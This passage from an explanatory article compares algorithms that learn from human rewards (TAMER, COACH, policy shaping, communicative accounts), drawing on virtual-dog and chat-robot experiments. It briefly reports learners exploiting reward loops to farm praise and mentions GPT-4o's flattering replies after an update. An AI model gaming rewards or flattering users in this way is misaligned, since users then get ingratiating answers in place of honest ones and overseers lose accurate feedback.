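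COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the reward to adjust the policy directly. Positive reward makes the action more likely, negative reward makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A weak reward for staying still therefore makes staying still slightly more likely, whereas TAMER could make it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues taught their robot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the techniques COACH was designed for, so the result is weak evidence of how well novices would do.

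The researchers had proved that the basic COACH rule reaches a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's rewards follow the advantage formula. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

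### A message to interpret

A child who gets a sweet for using the toilet could learn that the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that using it must be right because his parents rewarded it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They used reward loops, in which a learner can keep collecting reward by repeating the same actions. Someone teaching a learner that only seeks reward should avoid these loops, but someone teaching a learner that treats reward as information about what the teacher wants can reward every correct step.

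The task was to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 separate steps, all by different dogs, on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Under the rewards from 36 of them, a dog could have gained by walking in circles. For instance, a six-step circuit up the path and back through the garden earned a total of 1.20 on average, where the highest reward for one step was 1. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house.

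A teacher might reward small steps at first and then stop. To test this, the researchers had 41 people train a virtual dog programmed to improve and then behave perfectly for seven days in a row. Average praise for correct steps along the path fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4 but did not reach 0.

Finally, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Four of the six learning programs tried to maximise reward, and the other two inferred which policy the teacher probably had in mind. People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred a policy went into the house reliably. The others walked up and down the path collecting praise, and people did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path when the dogs exploited those rewards. All six kinds learned the task from a simulated teacher that mainly rewarded arriving at the house, but people didn't teach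 that way. The results were much the same when the learners were drawn as preschool children.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found something similar from the learner's side. People expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one.

Nearly all of Thomaz's first players managed to teach a reward-maximising robot, which seems to conflict with these results. Sophie's low discount factor and the irreversible steps in the recipe probably made the robot less likely to get stuck in loops. Sophie also received a built-in reward for finishing the cake.

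### Which account fits the two experiments?

The five accounts differ most in how an agent would treat the three habits that surprised the Cobot and Sophie researchers.

| Account | Reward meant for the next action | More praise than punishment | Silence from a satisfied trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | Credits the last action | Makes loops more likely | Counts as 0 and can lower the action's value |
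| Predict (TAMER) | Credits the last action | Does little harm if better actions earn more | Changes nothing |
| Evidence (policy shaping) | Credits the last action | Can make wrong actions look right | Changes nothing |
| Comparison (COACH) | Credits the last action | Strengthens any action that gets praise | Expects it, and changes nothing |
| Message | Could recognise it, but the tested model does not | Depends on what the agent knows about the teacher | Depends on what the agent knows about the teacher |

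Adding up the rewards fits none of the three habits. No account, as the researchers tested it, fits rewards aimed at the agent's future actions, because all five algorithms treat a reward as a response to something the agent has already done. They differ only in how they use that reward.

The communication account could go further by letting an agent consider more than one meaning for a reward. Suppose 30% of a player's object rewards are guidance and the rest are feedback. Guidance lands on an object Sophie has not just used 80% of the time, and feedback does so by mistake 5% of the time. When the player rewards such an object, the chance that she means "use this next" is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 87%, so Sophie could have picked up the bowl. The model that Ho and colleagues tested does not do this, since it treats every reward as an evaluation of the last action. Thomaz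 got a similar benefit more simply by giving players a separate guidance signal.

None of the accounts fully explains the positive bias. COACH's advantage formula can produce about the same share of positive signals as in Sophie's Kitchen. If an agent takes the good action 70% of the time, the formula gives a reward of 0.3 for each good action and −0.7 for each bad one, so 70% of the signals are positive. But most players were already sending more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was usually doing the wrong thing and the formula would have given mostly negative rewards.

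Ho and colleagues found no positive bias. The average rating in their first experiment was −0.03, practically zero. Their participants had to rate every step, on a scale that the instructions described as balanced, while Sophie's players could give no reward for an action. This suggests that the bias comes partly from when people choose to respond, not only from how they judge. Encouragement would also produce a positive bias, and of the five accounts, only communication allows for a reward that means "keep going".

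COACH seems strongest at explaining why satisfied users go silent, but its formula does not predict the decline in Cobot's rewards very well. Suppose User M valued a roll call at 1 and any other remark at 0. At the start, 22% of Cobot's actions were roll calls, so COACH predicts a reward of 0.78 for a roll call and −0.22 for anything else. In the earlier example, where User M was in a room with nine others, the share of roll calls rose to about 30%, which changes the predicted rewards to 0.70 and −0.30. The expected size of the reward per action, ignoring its sign, rises from 0.35 to 0.42, so User M should have responded slightly more. COACH predicts near-silence only if User M was often almost alone with Cobot.

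It explains the other trainers even less well. Cobot's policies for most of them stayed close to random, so the advantage of their favourite remarks hardly changed, but these trainers still stopped giving rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could also explain why trainers reward less over time. They suggest trying COACH in a chat room like Cobot's as future work.

Ignoring silence protects what an agent has learned, but it also loses information. SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues that resembles policy shaping, estimates how often a trainer responds to good and bad actions. Suppose right and wrong actions are equally common, and one trainer praises 30% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones. Her silence means the action was right with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. Another trainer praises 80% of right actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, so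 his silence means the action was right with a probability of only 20%. An agent would need enough rewards from each person to learn these habits, and most of Cobot's trainers gave too few. Senft and colleagues add that silence may only mean that a person reacted too slowly or did not want to interact.

### Newer systems

Researchers tested these accounts on small games, simple robots and signals from a button or slider. People now mostly give feedback to language models, often by typing. A user who types "no, make it shorter" tells the model that its last answer was wrong and what to do next. Such corrections are common in the chatbot conversations that Jin and colleagues studied, so people now put into words some of the guidance that Sophie's players gave through a coloured box. *Learning through Discernment* comes closest to the communication account, because its method interprets a user's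 reaction before scoring it.

Thumbs-up ratings still come without an explanation. A reward model that learns to predict them does much the same job as TAMER's predictor, so it also depends on people having considered the long-term effects of what they are judging. A Tetris trainer can see at once that a badly placed block will cause trouble, but a user rating a flattering reply, like those GPT-4o gave after its failed update, may not know what effects it will have.
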